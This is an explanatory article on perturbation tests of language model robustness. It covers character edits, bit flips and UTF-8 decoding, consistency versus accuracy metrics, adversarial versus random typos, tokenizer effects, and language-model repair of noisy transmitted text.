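# Character-level and bit-level input perturbations as tests of language model robustness

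## What is a perturbation test, and what can it show?

A perturbation test measures how much a language model's answers depend on small random errors in its input text. The tester randomly alters a prompt, for example by swapping a few letters or flipping a few bits in the bytes that encode the text, then runs the model on both the original (clean) prompt and the altered (perturbed) prompt and compares the answers. The perturbation rate is the share of bits, characters or words that the tester changes. The unit must be stated because changing one letter in 10% of the words leaves about 98% of the characters intact, while changing 10% of the characters independently damages about four in ten five-letter words.

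Developers use perturbation tests because benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions used to score models, are written in clean, edited prose, while people type in a hurry, scan old documents and paste text from corrupted files. If a model's score falls when a few letters change, the clean score overstates how well the model will work for those people.

### From prompt to answer

A language model does not take in letters directly. A program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

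p(i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature, a setting that the user or the provider chooses. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one step with a toy vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car", which at temperature 1 give probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes the next distribution from the longer text, so the answer grows one token at a time. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. With the same scores, "cat" has a probability of about 0.86 at temperature 0.5 and about 0.50 at temperature 2. (The paper prints 0.90 and 0.46, which do not follow from its scores.) The software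 can instead always take the most likely token, the rule that the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses to introduce generation.

The tokenizer may split a misspelled word into different tokens than the correct spelling, which can shift the probability of every later token. Often the output doesn't visibly change. If "cat" has a probability of 0.66 and "ball" has 0.24, a small shift leaves "cat" the most likely token, but if they have 0.45 and 0.44, the same shift can reverse their order. Once a single token differs, the model generates every later token from different text, so long answers can diverge after one early reversal. Random sampling can also make two runs on the same clean prompt differ, so a tester has to allow for that variation before attributing a difference to the typo.

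### The test, step by step

1. Choose a prompt, usually a benchmark question with a known answer.
2. Corrupt it. Fix the kind of damage and the rate, and let a random number generator pick the places. Record the seed, the number that starts the generator, so that others can reproduce the same damage.
3. Run the model on the clean and the perturbed prompt with the same settings.
4. Compare the two answers with each other and with the answer key.
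5. Repeat over many prompts and several seeds, since one draw may land on "the" and another on the word that decides the question.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, ran a test of this kind on four models, using benchmarks that included MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Their typo generator inserts, deletes, substitutes and transposes characters, taking the keyboard layout into account. They ran it at rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. They do not define the unit of the rate, but it is probably the share of words altered, since the generator samples words to alter. They kept the answer key the same throughout and the temperature fixed at 1.0.

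GPT-5.2 scored 85.7% on clean questions and 84.9%, 83.9% and 80.8% at the three typo rates. The 0.8-point drop at the lowest rate could be ordinary variation between runs. The results for the two small models in the test are more informative because they show a difference that could not be seen in the clean scores. Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B both scored 69.2% on clean questions, but at the highest typo rate Qwen scored 62.6% and LLaMA scored 50.1%.

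The results of a perturbation test depend on the details of how the text is corrupted. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, points out that each research group tends to write its own corruption code, and that small differences between these programs make results hard to compare. His tool, a software library from IBM Research, applies exactly one named perturbation per call, and its rule-based perturbations always give the same output for the same text, settings and seed. Combining two perturbations requires two chained calls, and their order matters. Capitalizing the words of "hello world" and then merging them gives "HelloWorld", but merging them first gives a different result. The tester must also decide which part of the prompt to corrupt. In the examples that Tran prints from a set of school science questions, only the question is changed, so a changed answer cannot come from a corrupted answer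 option.

### Accuracy drop and consistency

Such a test can report two quantities. Accuracy drop is the score on clean prompts minus the score on perturbed prompts. Consistency is the share of prompts on which the two answers agree, whether or not they are right. Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?":

| Answer to clean prompt | Answer to perturbed prompt | Outcome | Effect on accuracy drop | Consistent? |
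|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | right both times | none | yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | right, then wrong | raises it | no |
| Sydney | Canberra | wrong, then right | lowers it | no |
| Sydney | Melbourne | wrong both times, different answers | none | no |

A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia both before and after the prompt is perturbed is wrong but consistent. Accuracy cannot distinguish it from a model that switches between Sydney and Melbourne, because both answers are wrong. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) credits this objection to relying on accuracy to Chatterjee and colleagues.

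Suppose a model answers 100 questions, first in their original form and then with a perturbation. It is right both times on 70, right then wrong on 10, wrong then right on 8, wrong with two different answers on 7, and wrong with the same answer on 5. Accuracy falls by only 2 points, from 80% to 78%, but 25 answers changed, so consistency, the share of answers that stayed the same, is 75%.

The two scores do put limits on consistency. Write A for accuracy on clean prompts, A′ for accuracy on perturbed prompts and C for consistency. If every question has one right answer, then

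A + A′ − 1 ≤ C ≤ 1 − |A − A′|

Consistency is at least A + A′ − 1, because at least that share of the questions must be answered correctly both times. It is at most 1 − (A − A′), because a net loss in accuracy requires at least that share of answers to change. In the invented test, consistency is therefore between 58% and 98%. For a model that scores 97% and then 96%, the range narrows to between 93% and 99%, so the distinction matters most where models still make many mistakes.

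Real tests show the same cancellation. When Tran replaced words with others that people commonly confuse with them, the net change in accuracy was near zero on every model, although around fifty answers changed on each. He presents this result as a preview of an unfinished study. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) gives full counts for a related task, in which models locate buttons and fields on a computer screen. Changing the visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions (14.9%) between right and wrong. Of these, 378 went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right, and the net loss was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The count excludes predictions that moved from one wrong place on the screen to another.

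In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders. Flips were most common on questions where the two leading options had nearly equal probability to begin with, as the arithmetic of "cat" and "ball" would suggest. The gap between those two probabilities separated flipping questions from stable ones with a median AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The pattern held even among questions that the model got wrong in every order. More accurate models and settings also flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95, but flip rates can still vary widely within a single task. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026), prompts that gave Llama 3 70B similar accuracy on a medical-records task had very different flip rates when the researchers reworded them.

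Measuring consistency doesn't require an answer key, so a tester can do it on open-ended questions, given a rule for when two free-text answers count as the same. But a model can score well by repeating the same wrong answer. One that replies "C" to everything scores 100%, so a consistency score is of little use without an accuracy score.

### Random corruption and adversarial search

A random perturbation test estimates the average loss over errors of a given kind and rate. An adversarial test searches for the permitted edit that does the most harm, so it estimates the worst case. Over the same set of edits, the worst case is at least as bad as the average, but neither value determines the other. For example, if a model fails on only one edit in a million, a random test will almost certainly miss that edit, while an adversarial search may find it. Finding it would not show how the model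 handles ordinary typos.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much larger a random perturbation must be than the smallest possible one to change a classifier's label. Suppose the inputs are points in a space of d dimensions, and the shortest step that changes the label has length r. If the boundary between the labels is nearly flat, a step in a random direction must be about √d times r to change the label, because only a small part of that step points towards the boundary. With 10,000 dimensions, the random step must be about 100 times longer than the shortest one. The result applies to continuous inputs such as images, but a typo replaces one discrete symbol with another, so the result is only an intuition for text.

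In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared random token replacements with replacements chosen to harm a language model's predictions. They picked positions at random in passages of text and replaced the tokens there using each method. The the harmful replacements came from a search that used the model's own gradients to list the 50 that looked most harmful, tried them, and kept the worst. They measured the damage as average negative log-likelihood per token, which rises as the model assigns the text lower probability. For GPT-2, it was 3.92 on clean text. With up to 5% of the tokens replaced, it rose to 4.81 under random replacement and 5.38 under search; at 30%, it rose to 8.52 and 11.03. Search did more harm on all six models at both rates. The models are small, and four are versions of GPT-2 from 2019, but the comparison is well controlled because the positions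 and the number of edits match exactly.

The experiment also shows why a measured worst case is only a lower bound. When Chan and colleagues limited the attacker to one candidate, GPT-2's figure at 30% was 8.91. With 100 candidates, it worsened to 11.65. Their attacker did not choose which positions to change, and one that did might find still worse cases. Some published figures fall between the two kinds of test. *Brittlebench* (2026), for example, reports the drop from the clean score to the score under the worst perturbation in each group, which is the worst of a few edits that nobody optimized against the model.

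Which test to run depends on where the errors come from. For a model used by hurried typists, a test with random errors is suitable because it measures average performance. If users gain when the model fails, the test should measure worst-case performance, since a good result on random errors is very weak evidence of how the model handles errors chosen to make it fail.

### From translation systems to prompted models

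The systems tested in this part are obsolete, so their scores can't be used to judge current models, though the methods are still used.

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested systems that translated French, German and Czech into English. In every word long enough to allow it, they swapped two inner letters ("noise" became "nosie"), shuffled the inner letters ("nisoe"), shuffled all the letters ("iones") or replaced one letter with a neighbouring key ("noide"). On clean text, their French system scored 42.5 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. The score fell to 10.5 with swaps, 8.3 with wrong keys and 1.7 with full shuffling. Real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history lowered it to 17.4, but they had these for only about 41% of the words in the test text, so the error rates are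 not equal. A German speaker translated one of the scrambled sentences without trouble.

Training on damaged text helped mainly with the kinds of damage used in training. A French system that Belinkov and Bisk trained on wrong-key errors scored 38.9 on wrong-key errors but 16.9 on human misspellings, slightly lower than the misspelling score of the system without such training. Training on a mixture of damage that included human errors raised the misspelling score to 31.8 but lowered the score on clean text to 37.0. Belinkov and Bisk concluded that artificial noise was a poor substitute for human error. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), a follow-up on the same translation benchmark, found that artificial noise did help with human errors, so the question remained in dispute.

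Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, tested BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo, models that researchers at the time trained further for each task. They limited the edits to between one and four per text, and the first edit caused most of the damage. RoBERTa scored 93.1 when classifying unedited questions by type. Averaged over seven kinds of character edit, one edit lowered that score by 17.1 points and four lowered it by 18.9. ELMo, which builds its words from characters, lost only 8.8 points to one edit, though its score on unedited questions was lower, at 84.8. Moradi and Samwald also checked whether the edits preserved meaning. Twenty people judged 94% of the texts with character edits and mild word edits to be understandable and unchanged in meaning. They judged 49% of the texts with harsher word edits, such as deleting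 words or adding a "not", to be no longer meaningful, so failures on those texts are weak evidence against a model.

BERT-era classifiers chose from a fixed list of labels, whereas prompted models receive the task as text alongside the question and reply in text. A typo can therefore appear in the instruction itself, which is where benchmarks such as PromptRobust put their perturbations. Adversarial work also moved to prompted models. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used open models to search for harmful typos in reasoning questions, and the typos it found also lowered the scores of larger, closed models. More recent models are still affected by random perturbations, which in *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) lowered the accuracy of all seven models tested, by 6.9% for GPT-5-nano and 35.7% for the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, though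 the fall was not statistically significant for one model. These percentages are relative to each model's clean score, so a fall from 50% to 45% counts as 10%.

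## How is text corrupted at the level of characters and bits?

A tester can corrupt text at two levels. Character noise edits the letters a reader sees, while bit noise flips zeros and ones in the bytes that store those letters.

### Character operations

Most character noise consists of a few basic edits. For the word "planet", they give:

| Operation | Example | What remains of the original |
|---|---|---|
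| Insertion | plajnet | every letter, in order, plus one extra |
| Deletion | plant | all letters but one, with no sign of a gap |
| Substitution, uniform | plaqet | all letters but one; the wrong letter gives no hint of the right one |
| Substitution, neighbouring key | plamet | all letters but one; the wrong letter narrows down the right one |
| Substitution, look-alike | p1anet | nearly everything, since a list of look-alikes reverses the change |
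| Swap of neighbours | plaent | every letter, with two out of order |
| Full shuffle | eltnap | every letter, in random order |

Deletion and most substitutions destroy information because the original letter no longer appears in the text. The amount lost in a substitution depends on how the replacement letter is chosen. If a reader knows which letter is wrong, a uniform substitution leaves 25 candidates for the original, while a neighbouring-key substitution leaves about three if the wrong letter is "m", which sits next to "n", "j" and "k" on an English keyboard.

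Swaps and shuffles keep all of a word's letters but can do more damage than removing one. A word of six different letters has five possible neighbour swaps and 720 possible orders, so a full shuffle leaves far more possibilities to consider when recovering the word. Sometimes only the order of the letters distinguishes two words, as with "planet" and "platen" (the roller of a typewriter). In Belinkov and Bisk's translation tests, full shuffling did the most harm.

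Deleting a single character can also turn one word into another, such as "planet" into "plant". If this happens in the question "How much water does the planet have?", neither a model nor a person can determine which word the sender meant. A tester can avoid many such cases by rejecting edits that produce another dictionary word.

The same operation name can also refer to different edits in different tools. In one setting of the testing tool H2O Eval Studio, described on its documentation page *Perturbations*, "deletion" replaces a character with an "X". This turns "planet" into "planXt", which is easier to repair than "plant" because the gap is visible. How easily a reader can fill a gap also depends on which letter is missing. In *Robust Transmission of Punctured Text with Large Language Model-based Recovery*, Park, Noh and Yang (2025) left out letters, marked each gap with an asterisk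 and had GPT-3.5 Turbo restore the text. Their method scores letters by how many dictionary words would fit the gap. In "summer", it drops the "e" first, because only one word fits "summ*r". The model restored sentences better when they chose letters this way than when they chose them at random.

Some edits are invisible to a person. Tran's catalogue includes one that replaces the Latin "a" with an identical-looking Cyrillic letter and another that inserts zero-width spaces. Tran used Llama-3.3-70B to rate whether edited texts kept their meaning, and the character edits as a group scored low, even though people can read them. Because Llama processes text as tokens, the low scores may partly reflect its own difficulty processing damaged text. The test used only six original inputs.

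Neighbouring-key errors need a different definition for scripts in which one key press does not produce one character. For Chinese, *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizer choice affects a model, replaces a character with one that sounds similar or is close to it on the keyboard layout.

### The random procedure

This procedure covers insertion, deletion and substitution:

```
corrupt(text, rate, operation, seed):
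    start the random number generator with seed
    result = empty text
    for each character c in text:
        u = random number between 0 and 1
        r = random letter other than c
        if u >= rate:                     add c to result
        else if operation is insertion:   add c, then r
        else if operation is deletion:    add nothing
        else if operation is substitution: add r
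    return result
```

The program simulates neighbouring-key errors by replacing a character with one from the surrounding keys, and look-alike errors by choosing the replacement from a list. It can also swap a character with the next one, after which it skips past the pair so that no letter moves twice. Shuffling works on whole words, so its rate is measured in words.

Several small choices in this code change how much damage a given rate does:

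- **A fixed or a random number of edits.** At a rate of 10%, the procedure changes 10 characters of a 100-character prompt on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A tester who wants exactly 10 edits has to draw 10 positions instead.
- **Replacements that change nothing.** If r can equal c, about one substitution in 26 has no effect, and a 10% rate becomes 9.6%. With bits, the same slip halves the rate, because a random bit matches the old one half of the time.
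- **Spaces.** If the program treats spaces as characters, a deletion can merge two words, as in "theplanet".

If the text and seed stay the same, the procedure draws the same values of u at every rate, so raising the rate from 10% to 20% keeps all the earlier errors and adds more. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026), a study of models that detect events in Bangla text, builds its test sets cumulatively, corrupting about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the words. This makes the rates easier to compare, since a model cannot do better at 20% just because the errors happened to land on less important words.

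Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) point out in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that changing one character makes the tokenizer split the surrounding word again, so the change can affect more than that character.

### Flipping bits

Computers store text as bytes, which are groups of eight bits. UTF-8, the most common encoding for text, uses one byte for each unaccented English letter. The letter "e" is 01100101, and flipping a single bit has these results:

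| Bit flipped, counting from the right | New byte | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01100100 | d |
| 2 | 01100111 | g |
| 3 | 01100001 | a |
| 4 | 01101101 | m |
| 5 | 01110101 | u |
| 6 | 01000101 | E |
| 7 | 00100101 | % |
| 8 | 11100101 | not valid on its own |

A bit flip is therefore a substitution in which the possible replacements depend on the binary code. Flipping the sixth bit of an English letter does little harm because it only changes the letter's case, and most readers would hardly notice "hEllo". Other flips do more damage than a typo usually does. Flipping any one bit of a space replaces it with another character, such as "!", "0" or "(", so the words on either side run together. Flipping the seventh bit of a capital "J" produces a line break.

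The last row of the table needs a rule from outside the text. In UTF-8, a byte that starts with 0 is a complete character. A byte that starts with 110, 1110 or 11110 opens a character of two, three or four bytes, and every further byte of that character must start with 10. The byte 11100101 opens a three-byte character, but in English text the next byte is usually an ordinary letter, which starts with 0. The decoder, the software that turns bytes back into characters, then has to do something with the invalid byte. If the top bit of the "e" in "red" flips, common rules give:

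- **Replace:** "r�d", with a standard symbol for an unreadable character.
- **Drop:** "rd".
- **Reinterpret:** "råd", if the software reads the bytes in Latin-1, an older encoding in which every byte is a character.

The decoder's rule determines whether a flip becomes a marked gap, a deletion or a substitution. The decoder can also reject the whole text. A tester who discards rejected prompts and draws new ones will keep mainly the less damaged ones. At a bit-flip rate of 1%, about 63% of 100-character English prompts have at least one flipped top bit, so the tester would discard them. A bit-noise result is hard to interpret unless the tester states both the flip rate and the decoder's rule.

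The rule can also matter for answers, because many tokenizers split rare characters into single bytes, and a model can then generate bytes that do not form valid text. Moon, Hiraoka and Okazaki (2025), in *Bit-level BPE*, trained small translation models from scratch with a tokenizer of this kind. When translating from Japanese to Korean, the model produced invalid text in 1,522 of 5,000 test outputs. It had only 65 million parameters, and Moon and colleagues expect models trained on enough data to avoid such errors.

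### Converting between rates

Suppose each bit flips independently with probability p. An eight-bit character survives only if none of its bits flips, and a word of L letters only if none of its 8L bits flips:

P(character survives) = (1 − p)⁸

P(word survives) = (1 − p)⁸ᴸ

If each bit flips independently with probability p, an 8-bit character is corrupted with probability q = 1 − (1 − p)⁸, which is close to 8p when p is small. At p = 1%, a character stays intact with probability 0.99⁸ = 92.3% and a five-letter word with probability 0.99⁴⁰ = 66.9%. Character noise at 10% is only somewhat harsher, leaving a five-letter word intact with probability 0.9⁵ = 59.0%. A bit-flip rate of 1.31% corrupts 10% of characters.

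Equal nominal rates give very different results:

| Nominal rate | Characters intact | Five-letter words intact |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of bits | 92.3% | 66.9% |
| 1% of characters | 99.0% | 95.1% |
| 10% of bits | 43.0% | 1.5% |
| 10% of characters | 90.0% | 59.0% |
| 10% of words, one letter in each | 98.0% | 90.0% |

Converting the rates makes the number of damaged characters equal, but the damage can still be distributed differently. With character noise at 10%, a two-letter word stays intact 81% of the time and a ten-letter word 35% of the time. Character noise therefore damages long words more often, and these tend to carry the content of a question, whereas noise that picks words at random damages "of" as often as "photosynthesis". Swaps also affect more characters than their rate suggests, because each swap moves two letters, so swapping at 10% of positions can displace almost 20% of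 the characters.

The rate also affects how many bits flip in each damaged character. At p = 0.01, about 97% of damaged characters have exactly one flipped bit, so the table for "e" covers nearly all the damage to that letter. At p = 0.1, the share falls to 67%, and the rest have two or more flipped bits.

The formulas also assume that errors are independent. Errors in real transmissions often cluster, so several fall on the same word and more words stay intact at the same average error rate.

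### Scripts that use several bytes per character

Most Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters take three bytes in UTF-8, so each has 24 bits that can flip. If each bit flips with probability p = 0.01, such a character stays intact with probability 0.99²⁴ = 78.6%, compared with 92.3% for an English letter.

Chinese words are short, so bit noise doesn't damage Chinese text much more than English. With bit noise at 1%, a typical two-character Chinese word has 48 bits and survives 61.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for a five-letter English word. With character noise at 10%, the Chinese word survives 81.0% of the time and the English word 59.0%. A tester who compares the two languages at the same nominal rate could therefore find either one more fragile, depending on whether the rate applies to bits or characters.

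A bit flip also has different effects in Chinese and English text. Moon and colleagues give the example of the Chinese character 众 ("crowd"), which is encoded as 11100100 10111100 10010111. Eight of these 24 bits are the fixed markers of a three-byte character: the 1110 at the start and the 10 at the start of each following byte. Flipping any of them makes the sequence invalid. The other 16 bits identify the character, so flipping one gives a different character. Flipping the fourth bit from the right, for example, gives 伟 ("great"). One flip in three therefore makes the text invalid, compared with one in eight for an English letter, so the decoder's rule matters more. When a flip does give a valid character, it is usually unrelated in sound or meaning to the original, and no typist would produce it.

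The word "character" can be ambiguous. Bangla joins consonants into compound letters, which *Beyond Clean Text* lists among the sources of spelling errors in the language. A compound of two consonants looks like one letter, but UTF-8 stores it as three characters of three bytes each. A program that deletes one of these characters may remove only the invisible joiner and split the compound into two letters. If each bit flips with probability p = 0.01, all nine bytes stay intact only 48.5% of the time.

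### How well can language models repair bit errors?

The closest measurements come from research on radio transmission. In these studies, a simulated transmitter sends text as bits over a noisy channel, and a language model repairs the text that arrives. The studies give the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), where a higher number means less noise.

Park, Choi and Yang (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Data-Aided Channel Estimation with Large Language Models for MIMO Systems*, came closest to raw bit noise because they sent eight-bit characters without an error-correcting code. A standard receiver got 14.1% of the bits wrong at 1 dB and 1.06% at 10 dB. If those errors were independent, 0.2% of five-letter words would arrive intact at 1 dB and 65% at 10 dB. The actual percentages are probably higher, since the simulated errors cluster in transmissions with poor reception.

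They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 damaged texts. The receiver used parts of the repaired text as reference signals to measure how the channel distorts the signal. At 1 dB, 90% of the reference signals selected with the trained model's help were correct, compared with 64% for the same model without that training. When the receiver used every correction without checking, its estimate of the channel was worse than with no language model. The study doesn't report how much of the text the model restored, so we can't determine from it the bit rate at which the text becomes unreadable to the model.

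Other studies add an error-correcting code, which sends extra bits so that the receiver can fix some errors before the text reaches the language model. The remaining errors come in clumps. In *Short Wins Long*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2025) divided sentences of up to 64 characters into blocks of eight and coded each block separately. In one example, the receiver failed to decode one block of "Everything went back to normal in the town." and printed "ng went " as a run of symbols that included å, Ò and ¼. Symbols like these appear when software reinterprets each invalid byte as a separate character.

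They trained BART, a language model from 2019, on 200,000 pairs of damaged and original sentences and tested it on 500 sentences. The table gives the share of sentences with at least one wrong character at 1 dB:

| Coding | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| 8 short blocks | 58.3% | 30.0% |
| 16 shorter blocks | 93.4% | 54.9% |
| One long block | 53.3% | 49.1% |

Repair helped much more with short blocks than with long ones. Hao and colleagues attribute this to context, since the words around a failed short block are intact, while the failure of a long block can damage the whole sentence. Two prompts with the same share of wrong bits can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to repair. Even intact context can't always recover a missing word. If the channel destroys the last word of "The patient requires antibiotics", the rest of the sentence doesn't identify the medicine.

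Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CL-SEC*, tested how much context helps without the damaged letters. Their receiver first chose the most likely dictionary word at each position. It then blanked out the doubtful words, and a language model, mmBERT, filled them in from the surrounding text and the known word lengths. At 1 dB, with one of the two codes they tested, this lowered the bit error rate only from 0.463% to 0.457%. Combining the model's guesses with the receiver's probabilities for each bit cut the error rate to about one-ninth of that with the dictionary step alone. The model never saw the damaged words, so the small gain from context does not mean that language models are poor at fixing typos. It does show how much the surviving letters contribute. From context alone, a model may choose "encrypted" where the sender wrote "corrupted", since both fit the sentence.

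Models also make wrong corrections, which a receiver can filter out in ways that a chatbot cannot. In *LLM-Assisted LDPC Decoding via Syndrome-Verified Semantic Priors* (Park, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the phrase "our interests" arrived as "omy Y.tarests", and the language model changed it to "my interests". The receiver checked the changes against the extra bits of the error-correcting code, rejected "my", kept some of the letters of "interests" and ran its decoder again, which recovered the full phrase. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the language model, this procedure reduced bit errors by 73% at 2 dB, while running the decoder for twice as long without a language model reduced them by 21%. The language model's accepted corrections directly fixed only about a fifth of the repaired bits, and the decoder's second run fixed the rest.

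These results show that language models can use context to repair bit errors, but they are weak evidence of how models handle damaged prompts. The models in these studies were explicitly tasked with restoring text, and most were trained on damaged or masked text. They are also small or old by current standards. A prompted model has to answer a question, often without being told that the text is damaged. It may answer correctly without recovering every letter, or it may restore a plausible but wrong word and answer a different question.

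### Bit flips in prompts and in model weights

Few or no published studies seem to flip bits directly in a prompt and measure how a language model's answers change. None of the eleven character edits in Tran's catalogue flips bits directly. The term "byte-level noise" can also mislead. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024), which presents a model that reads bytes instead of tokens, uses the term for errors the model should withstand, but tests the model with character edits such as dropping 10% of the characters or randomizing capitals. Estimates of how bit noise affects answers are therefore mostly guesses based on character-noise tests and the arithmetic above. They are least reliable for invalid bytes, which ordinary typos never produce.

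Much of the work on "bit flips" in language models studies errors in the model's weights (the stored numbers that make it up) or in the memory it uses while running, rather than errors in its input text. These tests simulate hardware faults and attacks on hardware. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped random bits in the weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of 0.03%. It repeated the test with 500 random seeds and measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. Most runs stayed close to normal, but 26 exceeded a perplexity of 100, the study's threshold for catastrophic failure, and the worst reached 6,442.

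At the same rate, about 79% of 100-character English prompts would have no flipped bits. A flipped bit in a prompt affects only the answers based on that prompt, while one in the weights can affect every answer until someone reloads the model.

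## Why can one wrong character change so much of what the model reads?

A single wrong letter can replace one familiar token, the unit a language model reads, with several unrelated ones. Models that read bytes or characters avoid this problem, but they still lose much of their accuracy when letters are wrong or missing.

### How a typo changes the tokens

Most language models use subword tokenizers, which keep common words whole and split rare words into shorter pieces. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes. It finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text, joins the pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. To tokenize new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

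Suppose a tokenizer has learned the six merges below, which are invented for this example:

| Merge | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |
| 1. o + r | d, o, c, t, or | no change |
| 2. c + t | d, o, ct, or | d, o, ct, r, o |
| 3. d + o | do, ct, or | do, ct, r, o |
| 4. r + o | no change | do, ct, ro |
| 5. ct + or | do, ctor | no change |
| 6. do + ctor | doctor | no change |

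The program can't make the first merge, "or", because "doctro" has no "o" directly before an "r". Without "or", it can't build "ctor", so it can't build "doctor" either. Swapping two letters therefore turns one token into three.

Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector (a list of values it learned in training). The numbers don't show that "do", "ct" and "ro" contain the same letters as "doctor", so the model can only learn the connection from its training text.

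Real tokenizers split this typo in different ways, as examples in *TokSuite* show:

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro |
| GPT-2 and GPT-4o | doctor | doct, ro |
| mBERT | doctor | doc, tro |
| Comma | do, ctor | doc, tro |
| ByT5 | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |

ByT5 reads single bytes, so the typo only changes the order of its last two units.

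Some typos don't split a word. A tokenizer trained on web pages may have a token for "teh", because so many people type it for "the". *TokSuite* changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, and 6 of 14 models got it wrong, although each word has its own token. A misplaced space can split two words at once. The Llama 3.2 tokenizer splits the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("number of days") into its two words, but it splits "güns ayısı" into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı".

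### How many tokens change?

Tao and colleagues measured this effect with token-edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the clean sequence into the perturbed one. Changing the single token "doctor" to "do, ct, ro" takes one substitution and two insertions, so the distance is 3. Deleting the word takes one step. Across five tokenizers, substituting one character changed between 2.7 and 3.7 tokens on average, and deleting one word changed between 1.0 and 1.7.

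At equal perturbation rates, character noise changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as word dropout, which deletes words at random. At a rate of 10%, the distance between the clean and perturbed token sequences was 66% to 86% of the clean sequence's length for character noise and 9% to 11% for word dropout.

However, part of this ratio comes from the choice of units. In a text of five-letter words, the same rate produces about five times as many character edits as word deletions. The figures for single edits better measure the tokenizer's effect.

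### How quickly do outputs change?

Tao and colleagues then tested how much the noise changed the outputs of nine sentence-embedding models and 18 language models. A sentence-embedding model turns a sentence into a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The language models came from nine families and had 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The four types of noise were random character substitution, neighbouring-key typos, word dropout and the errors that scanning software makes, such as reading "rn" as "m". Rates ranged from 0 to 50%. The score for the embedding models was how well the similarity between two vectors matched human ratings of how similar the sentences were. For the language models, Tao and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) to compare the next-token probabilities after clean and perturbed text. JS is 0 when two distributions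 are identical and increases as they become more different.

They fitted this curve to each model's results:

ρ(ε)/ρ(0) = A·exp(−kε) + (1 − A)

- **ε** is the perturbation rate, written as a fraction, so 10% is 0.1.
- **ρ(ε)** is the score at that rate, and **ρ(0)** is the score on clean text.
- **k** is the decay rate. A higher k means that the score falls faster.
- **A** is the share of the clean score that noise can remove, and **1 − A** is the level at which the curve flattens out.

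For language models, 1 − JS(ε) replaces the left side of the equation.

For all nine embedding models, A was close to 1. Their decay rates were between 1.41 and 1.57 under word dropout and between 5.68 and 8.70 under character noise. On the fitted curves, a model loses half of its score when 44% to 49% of the words are missing or when 8% to 12% of the characters are wrong. The fit is rough for character noise. At 10% noise, the decay rates imply that the models keep 42% to 57% of their clean score, but they kept 51% to 63%.

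The models responded almost identically to missing words but less so to wrong characters. Tao and colleagues measured the spread between models as the standard deviation of their curves divided by the mean, averaged over the noise rates:

| Models | Word dropout | Character noise |
|---|---|---|
| Nine embedding models | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| 18 language models | 2.0% | 4.8% |

In a subset of eight language models, the spread was between 4.6% and 5.5% for neighbouring-key typos, scanning errors and swapped letters, so the result isn't limited to random substitutions. A tester can therefore use other models' curves to estimate how a new model will respond to missing words, but typos need more testing on each model.

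The similar response to missing words seems to come from training. Tao and colleagues trained eight text-reading models with different designs to give similar vectors to sentences with related meanings. Their decay rates under word dropout ranged from 2.1 to 9.7 before this training and from 1.41 to 1.57 afterwards. The same training reduced the spread under character noise only from 29.7% to 13.0%.

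Larger models were not more stable. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the divergence at 10% character noise rose from 0.306 for the 3-billion-parameter model to 0.362 for the 72-billion-parameter one. The larger model did not necessarily give more wrong answers, since probabilities can shift without changing which answer is most likely.

### Is the tokenizer the cause?

Tao and colleagues found that embedding models that share a tokenizer respond more alike to character noise. The spread was 14.2% across all nine models, but 5.6% and 8.6% in two groups that each shared a tokenizer. By itself, this is weak evidence that the tokenizer causes much of the difference between models, because models that share a tokenizer are often similar in other ways.

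Second, they kept the share of corrupted characters fixed and changed how the errors clustered. Errors in blocks of 12 characters hit fewer words than single-character errors did, and the token-edit distance per token fell from 0.73 to 0.36. The spread between models also fell, from 14.3% to 5.6%.

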